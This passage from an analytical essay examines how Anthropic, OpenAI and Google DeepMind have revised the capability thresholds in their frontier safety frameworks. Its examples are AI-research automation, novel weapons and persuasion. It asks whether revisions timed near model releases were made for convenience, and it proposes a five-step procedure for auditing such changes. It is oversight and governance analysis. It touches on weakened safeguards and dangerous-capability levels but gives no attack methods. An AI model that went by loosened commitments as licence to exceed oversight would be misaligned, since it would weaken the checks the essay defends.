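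| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress that is steady or slowing doesn't meet the AI research threshold, even if it would be far slower without AI | The threshold is meant to catch the start of self-reinforcing progress |

The March 2025 split is easy to defend because the old threshold combined two target conditions that might need different safeguards. A company could automate its junior researchers' work without greatly speeding up progress. In the same update, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the evaluations for each safety level before building models at the level below, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

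Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified that the threshold meant doubling the pace of overall progress, not researchers' productivity. In an example from the current policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9. Because these gains multiply, doubling the pace means a factor of 81 in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity is a far lower bar, since by the arithmetic Cotra uses, it might speed up overall progress by only about 20%. The clarification therefore raised the threshold considerably for anyone who had read it as referring to productivity. Anthropic wrote on its website that the edit didn't significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog.

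The largest change was to what Anthropic must do when a model passes a threshold. Under the 2025 policy, it could deploy or store such a model only with the required safeguards in place. If it couldn't put them in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Since version 3.0 of the policy, the strictest measures have been recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

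Anthropic gives a serious argument for changing its commitment. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the careless ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic also cites a report from the research institute RAND, which concludes that the highest standard of security for AI models is "currently not possible". It rejected the option of defining its future safety levels so that they were easy to meet, because that would go against the policy's spirit. But none of this is evidence that the stricter safeguards are unnecessary. Japan stopped screening because it seemed to have no benefit, whereas Anthropic changed its commitment because the disadvantages of acting alone were too great.

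The remaining firm commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model past the AI research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close behind, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them or delay. Neither commitment covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

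### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has also changed which risks it tracks and what it commits to do about them. Its 2023 framework covered persuasion, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as slightly above the threshold for Medium risk. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework, along with the Low and Medium levels, and said it would handle persuasion risks through usage rules and investigations of misuse. No model had reached High for persuasion, the level that would have blocked a release, so the change didn't remove an immediate obligation.

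Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had access to much the same research, so they probably disagreed more about what a framework is for than about what models can do.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Like Anthropic's rewrite, this makes the company's response to a dangerous capability depend on what rivals do, without changing how that capability is defined.

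### Do developers move thresholds when a model reaches them?

In August 2026 Zvi predicted that developers would find a way around any threshold that a model crossed harmlessly, though he doesn't document a case. He doesn't want rules that nobody can ever relax, because companies would then never write strict ones, but he thinks the bar for changing a rule is too low, especially when a release is waiting on it. He thinks a developer should sometimes accept real losses to keep a commitment it now considers silly, since people in a hurry to release a product will always find reasons why the rule shouldn't apply.

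The reply is that the early definitions were poor because companies wrote them before the capabilities existed. Anthropic found preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Versions 3.1 and 3.4 of its policy support this reply. Outside readers had noticed the ambiguity before version 3.1, and in version 3.4 the company admitted that the AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

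The timing of several revisions still looks bad. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to get ASL-3 safeguards. It rewrote the whole policy two weeks after admitting that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for entry-level research, and the current policy has no such threshold. It changed the definition of the threshold for novel weapons the month before it judged that Mythos 5 fell just short of it. It narrowed the AI research threshold a week before July 15, and METR thinks the company had plausibly crossed even the narrower version by that date.

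However, the timing of a revision is weaker evidence of motive than it seems. Suppose a developer releases a major model every two months. Half of all dates then fall in the month before a release, so an honest revision has an even chance of looking suspicious. Even if revisions made for convenience always came in that month, a revision in that month would only double the odds that convenience was the motive. Anthropic published five versions between late February and early July 2026, and some were bound to land near an awkward result. The four examples above also stand out because their timing looks suspicious.

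Most of Anthropic's later revisions made thresholds harder to reach or reduced the consequences of reaching them. Honest corrections to deliberately cautious first guesses would do the same, so the direction of the changes isn't enough to show whether the revisions were honest corrections.

A better record would show when someone first raised the problem with the old wording, and whether that was before anyone saw the new model's results. It would also show what the verdict would have been under the old rule, and whether the developer applied the safeguards anyway. For the insider exclusion, it would show whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard on the day it released Opus 4. That standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. If the company's security could not yet stop other insiders, the edit saved it from delaying the release or breaching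 its own policy, however good the reasoning behind the edit; otherwise, the edit made no practical difference.

The AI research threshold is the best evidence against the charge. Zinner reports that Anthropic narrowed the threshold in July and then declared in November that it had been met. That would be odd if Anthropic had narrowed the wording to avoid such a declaration. But the February rewrite had already removed most of the burdens that crossing the threshold would have imposed.

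The July revision still deserves a closer look. Under the new wording, AI's contribution doesn't count towards the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing down. A month later, Anthropic reported that its models had become a key factor in sustaining a faster pace that AI probably hadn't started, which is close to the excluded case. The exclusion makes sense if the concern is self-reinforcing progress, but it would help to know how close the company had come to the threshold under the old wording.

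### A procedure for revisions

The medical cases and the dispute over timing suggest five steps.

1. Before testing the next model, publish what is wrong with the current rule and what kind of finding would justify changing it. Judge any model already in testing under the old rule.
2. Apply the old and new rules to the same past models, and to any model still awaiting a verdict.
3. Report every verdict that changes, and whether the safeguards change with it.
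4. Ask someone independent to approve any change that makes a threshold harder to reach or its consequences lighter. A stricter rule can take effect at once.
5. Set a date for reviewing the change, and name the evidence that would reverse it.

The second and third steps work because a revision matters only for the models it reclassifies. Suppose the developer of the invented evaluation from earlier sections lowers the cutoff, at a base rate of 20%, so that sensitivity rises from 90% to 97% and specificity falls from 80% to 60%. Among 1,000 models, the evaluation then flags 14 more dangerous models and 160 more harmless ones. The change is worth making if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. With real models, only two or three verdicts might change, and people could discuss each one.

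Anthropic already does part of this. It publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a changelog. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's financial interests. Since version 3.2, the Trust has also had the power to approve the outside reviewers of risk reports. Anthropic could also give the Trust a veto over looser thresholds, a modest extension of that role.

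In its roadmap of safety goals, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. This is a rule against the kind of revision that Zvi expects, but it applies to the roadmap, and Anthropic has no equally explicit rule for its capability thresholds.

Other companies probably have more to improve. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Companies generally hadn't stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders have no earlier figure for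 judging whether a revision allows more risk. The assessment came before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so it doesn't show whether the rewrite helped.

The fourth step will tend to make thresholds stricter over time if companies can tighten a rule in a day but need permission to loosen it, and scientists will face more false alarms as a result. Developers may also respond by writing vaguer rules. A deadline for the independent decision would help, and in its policy Anthropic already asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. Developers could also put an expiry date on any threshold they set cautiously because they know little. People would then expect it to be loosened later and have less reason to be suspicious.

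### The procedure applied to novel weapons

The Next Web reported that version 3.3 changed "significantly help" to "functionally substitute". This change is a good test of the procedure because it probably altered some verdicts. In the table, the verdicts under the old wording are estimates from the evidence Anthropic has published.

| Model | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" | Does the verdict change? |
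|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Probably not crossed | Not crossed | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Undetermined, probably crossed | Not crossed, but close | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Undetermined | Not crossed | Yes |

Opus 4 is unlikely to give significant help with a new weapon, because its advice contained errors. Mythos 5 did work that several experts would otherwise have taken to a specialist, and it would be hard to deny that this is significant help. The evidence on Mythos 5.1 is more mixed. A full comparison would apply every clause of both versions of the definition, since a revision can loosen one part and tighten another.

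If Anthropic had kept the old wording and been as cautious as it is with its lower weapons threshold, it would have treated Mythos 5 as past the higher threshold. Its safeguards would have changed little, since it extended its biology filters anyway. But the new wording meant that Anthropic did not have to announce that its best model had reached a level at which it recommends that developers have security even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

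The substance of the revision seems reasonable. "Significantly" had no agreed meaning, and the shortage of leading specialists is a plausible reason few groups could develop a new weapon. But the new wording doesn't cover a model that makes many ordinary teams much faster without replacing anyone.

The procedure was weaker. Anthropic logged the change on the day it took effect and gave the reason in a single clause. Anthropic's August risk report has a section on the new definition, but the company had already used that definition to judge Mythos 5.

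Under the five steps, Anthropic would have published its objections to the word "significantly" before it began testing Mythos 5, and reported a verdict on the model under both wordings. The Trust might have approved the new definition on condition that the old one stayed in the policy as a warning level. Mythos 5 would then have reached the warning level, or come too close to rule it out, without reaching the new threshold. Reporting both results describes the evidence better than either verdict alone. The review could be due after six months or when a model clearly outperforms Mythos 5, whichever comes first. Anthropic could also say in advance that it would restore the old wording if a trial showed that ordinary teams with the model got much further than similar teams with 2023 tools, even if they still couldn't match a leading specialist.
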